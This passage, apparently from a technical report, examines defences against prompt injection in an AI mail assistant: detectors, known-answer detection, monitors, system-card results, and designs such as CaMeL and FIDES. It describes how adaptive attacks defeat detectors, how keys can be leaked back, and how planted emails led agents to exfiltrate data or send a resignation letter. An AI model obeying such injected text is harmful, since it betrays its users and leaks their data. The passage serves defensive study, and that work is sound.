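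Signals inside the model come from the actual call. The calculation in V-Steer's second step estimates whether the system rule or the user instruction has more influence on the answer, and Zeng and colleagues report that a comparison of this kind closely tracks violations. An operator of an open model could log this estimate and raise an alarm when the user instruction has more influence. But the calculation covers only the first token of the answer, which may reveal little about an email that an agent sends after a paragraph of reasoning. The role probes that Edelman and colleagues built detect text that the model takes for a user's, but they don't detect when the model ranks a rule too low.

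Kariyappa and Suh tested a simpler approach: having the same model check for conflicts as a separate task. In their English and French experiment, Gemma detected the conflict almost every time, even after eight exchanges, by which point it never followed the rule. They used this ability to build two monitors. The input monitor runs alongside the main call and checks whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. If it finds a conflict, the harness discards the answer, inserts a warning and calls the model again. The output monitor checks the finished draft and, if the draft breaks a rule, has the model rewrite it.

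The input monitor added 17% to the median response time on harmless requests, and the output monitor added 48%. The output monitor removed 81% to 99% of the failures on fixed conflicts over formatting, depending on the model. It was much weaker against attacks that adapted to the defended model, where it reduced successful attacks by 30% for GPT-5.3. The input monitor reduced them by 45%.

In almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, the input monitor had detected the conflict and raised an alarm, but the model broke the rule again after the warning. The harness could use the same alarm to disable the tool for sending mail until a person has looked at the message. That would block those attacks regardless of the model's output, but an employee would have to spend some time on each false alarm.

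## Screening incoming text for injected instructions

Detection software could catch the line about the ten invoices in the stranger's enquiry before the model reads it. A detector examines each incoming email, document or tool result and returns a verdict or a score that estimates how likely the text is to contain an injected instruction. It flags text that scores above a chosen threshold, and the harness can then drop the text, cut out the suspicious passage or ask a person. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of hostile texts that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

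### Trained classifiers

Most detectors are small language models trained on examples of ordinary text and known injections. They need little enough compute to run on every email. Many can read only a few hundred tokens at a time, so the harness has to split long documents, and each piece is another chance of a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per piece and the errors are independent, a harmless document in ten pieces raises an alarm 9.6% of the time.

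An operator also has to know what a classifier's labels mean. PromptGuard, Meta's detector, had separate labels for injections and for jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model past its safety training. *PromptShield*, a 2025 study of a rival detector, used PromptGuard's "jailbreak" label to measure injection because PromptGuard's developers had said it was the closer match.

A classifier can learn to recognize words that are common in attacks rather than the attacks themselves, a problem that *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examines. Such a classifier may flag a normal business email that says "Please ignore my previous message, the attachment was wrong" because it resembles a classic injection. It may also miss an attack written as a polite note about a new invoice procedure, because the note contains no suspicious words.

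Published scores often don't show how well a detector handles unfamiliar text. PromptSentinel-X, a classifier from 2026, reached 98.49% accuracy with 0.5% false alarms on 465 texts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes a competing detector, argues that the low false-alarm rate was expected because the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts. The test was also small, since 0.5% of 465 is about two texts.

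*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors on data unlike their training data. Two of them, from Protect AI and Deepset, were built from the same small model. Protect AI's detector caught 8% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless texts. Deepset's caught 99.8% of the injections but wrongly flagged 82.4% of the harmless texts.

### A second model as judge or cleaner

A general-purpose model can also judge the text. In *PromptShield*'s version, the judge receives a definition of prompt injection and the suspect text, and has to answer 1 for an injection or 0 for none. The software records any other answer as 0, which is risky in a live system because an attacker can get through just by causing a malformed answer. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test set for web pages, mostly leaves failed and malformed answers out of its error rates. A harness has to handle every email, so it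 should treat an unreadable verdict as an alarm.

A model judge's detection and false-alarm rates depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, one prompt caught 11% of indirect injections with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and another caught 93% with a false-alarm rate of 18.9%. Results for "a model as judge" are therefore hard to interpret without the prompt.

Other detectors use a model's internal activity instead of its answer. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) feed the text to a model and apply a probe, like those in the role-confusion experiments, without having the model write a response. *When Benchmarks Lie* describes a similar detector that caught 68.2% of indirect injections at a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, compared with 46.0% for the best usable judge at the same rate. These detectors need access to the model's internal activity, but an operator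 whose assistant runs on a hosted model can screen text with a separate small open model.

Instead of blocking a text, software can paraphrase it to try to break up any injected instruction. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which such methods either stopped few attacks or made the application worse at its normal work. For the mail assistant, a paraphrase might change an invoice number or make a deadline sound less firm, and the employee would have no reason to suspect it. The paraphrasing model might also follow the injected instruction or restate it more clearly.

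### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection uses a model's weakness as the test. The detector works as follows:

1. It generates a random string, the secret key.
2. It asks a model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspect email.
3. If the key is missing from the answer, the detector concludes that something in the email distracted the model, and flags the email.

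Written as a rule, with g for the detection model, s for the instruction containing the key k, and x for the suspect text:

x is contaminated if k ∉ g(s + x), and clean otherwise

In Liu and colleagues' tests, this method flagged up to 10% of harmless texts and missed up to 21% of optimised attacks when it used an ordinary model. Their detector, DataSentinel, uses a model that they deliberately made more vulnerable to injections. They train it by alternating between two steps. First, they optimise injections to both evade the detector and mislead the application's own model. Then they adjust the detection model so that it fails to repeat the key when it reads those injections but repeats it when it reads clean text.

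Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on about 35,700 contaminated texts. It raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of any type of attack. They acknowledged that it was weaker when the attacker wanted the application to get its usual task wrong, since such a text needs no new instruction. Their clean texts were mostly short items such as film reviews, news sentences and phone messages. Business mail contains far more requests, so a model trained to follow any instruction in its input might well raise more false alarms there.

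Three months later, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found a flaw in the method itself. The attacker cannot guess the key, but doesn't need to, because the key is in the same prompt as the attacker's text. The detector assumes that a model under an attacker's influence will fail to return the key, yet the attacker can influence it to return the key. Choudhary and colleagues write the probability of a miss as a sum:

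P(miss) = ε₁ + ε₂

Here ε₁ is the probability that the model does the test task despite the injection, which is an ordinary error. ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injected text. An adaptive attacker can write that text so that following it also yields the key. DataSentinel's training reduces ε₁ by making the model more likely to follow injected text, which increases ε₂.

The attack required no optimisation or access to the model's internals. DataSentinel detected between 1.3% and 12.7% of the contaminated texts for six of the seven injected tasks, and 53.5% for the seventh, summarisation, which was part of its training. In the best case for the attacker, the text got past the detector and made the application's model do the injected task about 88% of the time.

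Choudhary and colleagues also claim that DataSentinel's training brought no real gain in robustness, because the untrained model missed only 4.5% to 11.7% of their attacks. That comparison is unfair because the untrained model also flagged 79% to 100% of the clean texts, and a detector that flags nearly everything will miss very little. Training made the detector usable against known attacks but left it almost useless against Choudhary and colleagues' attack.

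### When hostile text is rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if few texts are hostile. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among a million documents, 100 are hostile and 999,900 are harmless. The detector catches 95 of the hostile documents, misses 5, and raises 9,999 false alarms. In general, if p is the share of hostile documents, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

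share of alarms that are real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

which here is 95 ÷ 10,094, or 0.94%. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, checking them takes about 336 hours. Most people would start clicking "allow" long before that.

The next table applies the same calculation to the rates that *When Benchmarks Lie* measured. The company's own mail would give different false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Caught, out of 100 | False alarms in a million documents |
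|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 |
| Judge, least suspicious prompt | 11% | 1.4% | 11 | about 14,000 |
| Judge, best usable prompt | 46.0% | 3.5% | 46 | about 35,000 |
| Classifier on internal activity | 68.2% | 3.5% | 68 | about 35,000 |
| Protect AI | 8% | 4.2% | 8 | about 42,000 |
| Judge, most suspicious prompt | 93% | 18.9% | 93 | about 189,000 |
| Deepset | 99.8% | 82.4% | 100 | about 824,000 |

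Overall accuracy is misleading here, since a detector that never flags anything would classify 99.99% of these documents correctly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends fixing a low false-alarm rate first and then comparing how many attacks each detector catches. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one harmless document in 10,500, for half of the alarms in the example to be real. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, an operator would need to run it on about 30,000 harmless emails without a single alarm. A company has that many emails in its archive, so it can run this test itself.

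The share of real alarms also depends on which emails the detector screens. If the harness screens only emails from first-time outside senders, and one in 100 of those is hostile, 49% of the alarms are real at the same error rates. Using a second detector to check each alarm can also raise the share. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would confirm 90 of the 95 real alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones. But two classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

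### Attackers who adapt

The base-rate example assumes that the detector catches 95% of attacks whatever the attacker does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how well such figures hold up. It covered 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In each attack, the attacker proposed a text, observed how the defended system responded, and revised the text. Software did this by search, by reinforcement learning or by following the model's gradients. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes.

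The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences and bypassed DataSentinel in every case tried. The table gives results on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, where the automated search had up to 800 attempts per scenario. The last column is for GPT-5 Mini and the others are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median attempts to first success | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
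|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the model makes the same tool calls, MELON flags an attack, since the original request cannot have caused them. Like known-answer detection, it works only if the attacker doesn't exploit the difference between the test and the real run. PIGuard, another trained classifier, held up best, but the assistant completed only about half as many user tasks with it. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much.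 In some scenarios, it also removed the data the attacker wanted to steal because it mistook that harmless data for an attack. Nasr and colleagues left those scenarios out of its score.

A fixed test can be misleading. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a detector that detected nothing would have scored perfectly on that test. The adaptive search still succeeded against the model in 75% of scenarios.

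These attackers had information that a stranger writing to the mail assistant would lack. The search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the human competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, while a stranger would see at most a reply. But several of these detectors are free to download, so an attacker can test messages on a copy and send only one that passes.

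On the 29 scenarios that both people and software attempted, the software's search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each. Individual submissions succeeded far less often, with a rate of only about 1% against GPT-5 Mini protected by PromptGuard. An operator who looked only at that rate would think the assistant was safe, although a persistent group would get through.

Nasr and colleagues also found that defences that trained a model on a fixed collection of attacks failed like the others. Attacks on one of these defences succeeded 2% of the time in the fixed AgentDojo test, but 96% of the time when attackers searched for ones that worked. In earlier work on image recognition, lasting gains came only from generating new attacks against the current model throughout training. Model developers have since adopted this approach for language models, and the newest models resist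 injection much better than those in the table.

### Injection rates in system cards

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These results mostly measure how well the model itself resists injection, which determines how many attacks a detector still has to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections, the share of attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged per query. For direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions, the share reached 99.99%. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

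Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the card's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Figures for earlier Claude models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat's articles on the cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

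| Model | Test | Added safeguards | One attempt succeeds | At least one of several succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 2025 | Not specified | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | On | – | 57.1% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Off | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Off | 7.03% | – |
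| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | On | 2.09% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 2026 | Not specified | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 2026 | Not specified | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, 2026 | Not specified | – | 16.5% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 2026 | Not specified | – | 20.0% in 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test | Not specified | 0.21% | – |

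Only rows with the same test are comparable. In the coding rows, Opus 4.8's worse result than the older Opus 4.6 could reflect a stronger attacker. For the same reason, OpenAI's 0.21% and Anthropic's 0.2% don't show that the two models are equally robust. For Google, the closest comparison is from November 2025, when The Decoder reported attack success rates of up to 92% on Gray Swan's benchmark for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

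An operator also cannot calculate the success rate for many attempts from the rate for one. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in 99% of cases, but the measured figure was 63%. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others. A low average can therefore hide a few tasks on which attacks nearly always succeed, and the operator needs to know whether its application includes one.

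Safeguards around the model can greatly reduce the share of prompt injections that succeed. In Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Without them, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 7.6% under an older set of safeguards and 1.4% under an improved set. These are shares of all attacks, so the attacker could have eventually breached a higher share of environments. Anthropic still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" at the time.

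Opus 5 then recorded no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, a result The Decoder reported under the title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The calculation used for the conflict tests gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the attack success rate for similar scenarios and attackers. On Gray Swan's broader test, attacks on the same model still succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, and an attacker can easily send 15 emails. Progress since 2025 has been large, but neither result shows that prompt injection is solved.

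### Why a filter on text cannot be complete

Whether a sentence acts as an instruction depends partly on the employee's task, as with the email asking about the next model's release, and partly on who sent it. Suppose an assistant processing new mail reads "Please send the signed contract to the address below." This is a legitimate request if it comes from the finance director, but it may be an attempt to steal the contract if it comes from a stranger. A filter that receives only the text must classify both messages the same way, so it will get one of them wrong. Better training cannot fix this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

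Whether a text is harmful also depends on the model. An instruction in an unusual encoding is meaningless to a model that cannot decode it, so a text that was harmless may become an attack when the company switches to a model that can.

An operator can give the detector more context, such as the sender's provenance label, the employee's request and the list of available tools. This settles some cases, but the detector then has to decide what the employee wanted and what the sender was entitled to ask, which is the same problem the assistant faces. Many of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study presented the harmful action as a routine step in the user's task and showed no clear intention to override anything. Detectors could not flag them without also flagging a lot of ordinary text. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that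 OpenAI now compares injection to the social engineering of human employees and no longer treats it as only an input-filtering problem.

There is also a mathematical result, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). It uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a set amount of computation that nobody can shorten. Roughly, the theorem runs as follows:

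1. Take any source of varied, innocent prompts and any language model.
2. There is then a second source, about as fast as the first, that hides harmful requests inside prompts that look innocent.
3. There is also a second model, which behaves almost exactly like the original but can open the puzzles and act on the hidden requests.
4. If time-lock puzzles are secure, no filter that runs much faster than this second model can reliably tell the two sources apart.

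*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) explains the idea in terms of resources: a text can look innocent to a weak observer while a stronger model finds the instruction in it. This matters for the usual arrangement, in which a small classifier that uses little compute screens input for a large model.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It proves that such a model exists, but someone would have to build it to solve the puzzles. It doesn't show that the model behind the mail assistant is one, or that every filter fails on the attacks people actually use. It concerns prompts that elicit harmful output, so applying it to an email is a natural extension of what it states. It also doesn't rule out filters that use as much computation as the model they protect. An operator could pay for one, at roughly the cost of running the assistant twice,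 but that filter would still fail on the contract sentence, which has two readings, if it saw only the text.

### Using an imperfect detector

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as part of a defence, because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Many attackers will copy a known injection into thousands of emails without testing it against any software. Catching these attacks also makes the remaining incidents easier to investigate.

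Detectors can also slow down a more determined attacker. In the search attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success rose from 13 without a defence to 46 with PIGuard. Each failed attempt on the live system is an email the company can log. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, five alarms from one new sender in an afternoon are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm, so the harness should count alarms by sender rather than judge each email alone. This won't catch an attacker who rehearses offline or keeps changing addresses.

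The best response to an alarm depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the harness deletes every flagged email, the company in the base-rate example loses 9,999 genuine messages for every 95 attacks it stops. If the harness instead keeps the email out of the assistant's prompt but leaves it in the inbox for the employee to read, a false alarm takes a minute of their time.

The operator must not loosen the assistant's permissions, such as those for sending mail, because a detector has passed the text, since an adaptive attacker will have chosen a text that passes. Multiplying the detector's error rate by the model's is equally unsafe, because a subtle request that looks like ordinary work is likely to get past both. A detector that misses 5% of attacks and a model that follows 0.2% of them would together let through one attack in 10,000 only if their failures were independent.

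## Limits enforced outside the model

The mail assistant can still do what its rules forbid even when every check on its prompt passes. At half past four, the digest of the system prompt matches, the Hamburg instruction is present word for word, the strangers' emails are in correctly labeled tool messages, and the detector has flagged nothing.

The model may disobey the domain rule, as models sometimes do when tested with conflicting instructions. It may also believe a forged message that claims to be from the operator. In Chen's trials, a fake policy update led models to break a rule that the harness had pinned in the same prompt. An email may also mislead the model without instructing it to do anything. For example, a fraudster posing as a supplier might send an invoice with a new bank account number. The assistant copies the number into its summary for the finance team, which then pays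 the fraudster.

Such failures have occurred in real products. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability that let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files.

### The domain rule as an action check

An action check puts ordinary code between the model's proposal and its effect. For the domain rule, it works like this:

1. The model proposes a call to the send tool, with recipients, text and attachments.
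2. The harness holds the call and passes it to a small program that never sees the prompt.
3. The program collects every address, including those in the copy and blind-copy fields, and takes the part after the @ sign.
4. It compares each domain with the company's list. The match has to be exact, because if the company owns company.example, somebody else may own company.example.net.
5. If every domain is on the list, the program sends exactly the message it checked. Otherwise it blocks the message and logs the attempt.

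A comparison of domains gives the same result whether the model followed an injection, accepted a forged update or misread an address. Repeated attempts don't change that result, although they eventually get past a detector.

The check covers only the route it guards, so the assistant must not have any other way to reach the mail server. An internal mailing list may also include outside members. Data can also leave in a web address. If an attacker persuades an agent to open a link containing the text of an email, the website's owner receives that text. OpenAI has a separate safeguard against such leaks, but notes that the safeguard does not guarantee that the page itself is trustworthy.

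The domain check also doesn't stop harmful emails sent within the user's company. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the Atlas browser agent that OpenAI's own attack software found. A planted email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the letter. The chief executive's address is internal, so the domain check would have allowed it.

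### Which rules code can enforce

Code can enforce a rule if it can compare something definite in the proposed action with something that the model and outsiders cannot change.

| Rule | What code compares | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No mail outside the company domain | Each recipient's domain | An internal list forwards the mail outside |
| No purchase over $100 | The price, and the total of recent purchases | The agent buys something useless for $90 |
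| Ask before deleting mail | The employee's recorded approval of this deletion | The employee approves without reading |
| No mail to Hamburg until the lease is signed | The lease's status in the contract system | Someone entered the wrong status |
| Forward only relevant invoices | Nothing definite | The model misjudges relevance |
| Be discreet about the reorganisation | Nothing definite | The model hints at it in a polite reply |

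When an action needs confirmation, the employee has to approve that exact action. If the approval covers only "send the report", the model could change the attachment afterwards. The harness can prevent this by storing a digest of the recipients, text and attachments with the approval, and accepting each approval only once. The approval also has to come from a button that the model cannot press.

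Conditions are harder to enforce because code needs evidence that they hold. The structured rules in Santos-Grueiro's design also have a field for this evidence. For the rule that allows deletion only after a verification succeeds, the field would point to the verification system's own record. An email saying it succeeded would not count. Code can then confirm that the record exists, but not that the verification was thorough.

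A model can estimate whether text meets a rule about tone or relevance, and code can act on that estimate. Shah and Kathrotia describe systems that divide the work this way, but a hostile email can still mislead the model.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading the mail

The resignation letter was harmful because an outsider's email had caused it, which can't be determined from the recipient's address. Two designs use provenance to limit how outside text can lead to actions.

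Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It builds on an idea of Willison's from 2023, which splits the work between a privileged model that plans and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how the privileged model writes its plan as a program. For the employee's request to summarise the mail since lunch for the finance team, the program might be:

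```
mails = read_mail(since="13:00")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", mails)
send_mail(to="finance@company.example", text=summary)
```

The privileged model writes this program from the employee's request and the tool descriptions, before anyone opens an email. An interpreter then runs the program line by line. It stores the emails in a variable that the privileged model never sees, and passes them to the quarantined model for the summary. If an email contains a request for the last ten invoices, the quarantined model may well respond by writing something odd in the summary, but it cannot send anything, and the program has no step that forwards invoices.

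A fixed plan can still use data that an attacker has altered. If the employee instead asks the assistant to send the minutes to the address in Maria's last email, the program has to take the recipient from that email, so anyone who can alter it can redirect the minutes. CaMeL therefore attaches "capabilities" to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny". For the minutes, the policy could deny the call if the recipient isn't permitted to read them.

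An attacker can still influence which part of the plan runs. If the plan contains "if an invoice is overdue, alert the director", a fake overdue invoice triggers the alert. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can only select among steps the privileged model has already written.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

With CaMeL, the plan has to anticipate everything. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists its permitted readers. Combined data takes the lower trust, as in the rule for summaries described earlier, and keeps only the readers that its parts have in common:

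readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Anna and Ben may read a contract, and Ben and Carla may read an email, a text based on both may go only to Ben.

Suppose the employee asks, "If someone wants a meeting, put it in my calendar."

1. The planning model receives the request in a trusted context and calls the mail tool.
2. The emails are untrusted, so the harness puts them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
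3. The planner has an isolated model check the variable for a meeting request. The software restricts the answer to yes or no.
4. The planner reads that answer.
5. If it is yes, the planner has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into a second variable, which the planner does not open.
6. The planner calls the calendar tool with the second variable, and code checks the labels before the call goes ahead.

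A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction, so the operator can write a policy that allows it in step 6. The answers have more influence as the number of questions grows, since ten of them can select among up to 1,024 courses of action. The planner can also read the emails directly, but its context then becomes untrusted, and code blocks many of its later actions.

FIDES has two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential action, such as sending mail, only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. The operator can also require a trusted recipient while allowing message text from untrusted sources. The confidentiality policy allows data to go only to its permitted readers. This policy alone doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits what a successful one can disclose.

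Both designs assume that the employee, the planning model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. An altered tool description or chat template would reach the planner as trusted text, so the operator still needs the digest checks. The operator also still needs the plain domain check, because an employee who deliberately asks for the figures to be sent to a private address counts as trusted.

### Security and completed tasks

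Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, using GPT-4o. The last four columns show the share of user tasks completed when nobody attacked.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
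| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding the emails in variables prevented most injections, but only the checks stopped them all. Across the four environments, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks, while FIDES with checks completed 50%. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES gained 27 points on the travel tasks.

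The zeros depend partly on how Costa and colleagues scored the attacks and labelled the data. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks on FIDES with checks succeeded, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspection. They also excluded attacks that changed only the text of an answer, as the false account number does. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An operator has no list of the fields attackers will use and must decide which ones a stranger could have written.

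A model can pass a policy check without acting sensibly. One banking task required the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. Because it hadn't read that untrusted text, its context still counted as trusted and the policy allowed the change.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance". By contrast, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such designs reduce task performance on the same benchmark by up to 30%.

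Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models and teams of agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attacks for each model and setting:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
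| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When each agent ran CaMeL, the few attacks that succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised the answer and asked a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted request to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator treated the summary as data but pasted it into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner read the whole instruction as a trusted request and added the outside email to its plan.

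Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving each agent a trusted instruction and a separate set of variables that its planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. However, Garby and colleagues found that in the current interpreter, a value can keep its trusted label even when untrusted data decides whether the program changes it. The argument that Multi-CaMeL is secure depends on label tracking working correctly, and 949 failed attempts using fixed attacks don't show that it always does.

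### Lost usefulness

FIDES and CaMeL both block some legitimate work. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. That is useful when the file is genuine, but injections work the same way. FIDES blocks most of these actions once the planner has opened the file, while a CaMeL plan can't include a step that appears only in the file.

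How much an agent loses under these limits therefore depends on its work. Costa and colleagues count about 43% of banking and Slack tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads, but only 5% of workspace tasks, which involve email, calendars and files. An assistant that mostly summarises mail would lose much less than one that carries out requests found in the mail.

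CaMeL also reduces task completion less with better models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion for those two by another 0.85 points. Some failures came from a mismatch that an ordinary agent might have noticed. An agent asked for data from one period returned data from another, and the fixed program carried on with it.

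Kolluri and colleagues object to how researchers measure the loss. A protected agent usually has to finish without help, while the unprotected agent in the comparison takes every action unchecked, as if a person had approved them all. Many real products do ask before consequential actions. So they counted the approvals that each agent would need for the tasks it completed, here with the model o3-mini on AgentDojo:

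| Agent | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed without any |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with label checks, asks if a check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, asks if a check fails | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, asks if a check fails | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES with a planner that knows the policies and can look for a route that complies with them. Label checks let the assistant do more by itself than it could if a person had to approve every email, but it still completes fewer tasks than it would if the operator trusted a well-trained model to send mail without asking.

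### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval requests when there are too many. Prudentia reduces the number of requests further by asking people to approve data instead of individual actions. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the employee can endorse the email once, and the agent carries out all ten without asking again.

That single click is riskier than any of the ten would have been. Endorsement relabels the email as trusted, so the checks no longer block a planted eleventh item if the employee overlooks it. The request should therefore show the email's sender and full text, and the harness should generate it from its own records so that an attacker cannot reword it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such requests to future work. Their security results on AgentDojo assume that a person would reject every malicious action.

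On WASP, a test with simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. But the users' tasks were just posting a comment or upvoting a post, which the agent could do without reading any untrusted text. Keeping a task separate from untrusted text is harder when the agent has to answer a customer's question, because the answer depends on what the customer wrote.

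### Whether anyone expects a complete fix

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its position in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues there that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. A program can fully prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, because the database then never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data.

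David C therefore advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and to be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection. He suggests that the task may not suit a language model if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because they can reveal an attack early.

He recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of any party whose information it processes, a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A mail assistant that has opened a stranger's email could do only what the stranger may do. The basic agent with policy checks in Costa and colleagues' table works roughly this way, and its completion rate on workspace tasks fell from 75% to 37%. CaMeL and FIDES recover part of that loss by keeping the stranger's text away from the planner.

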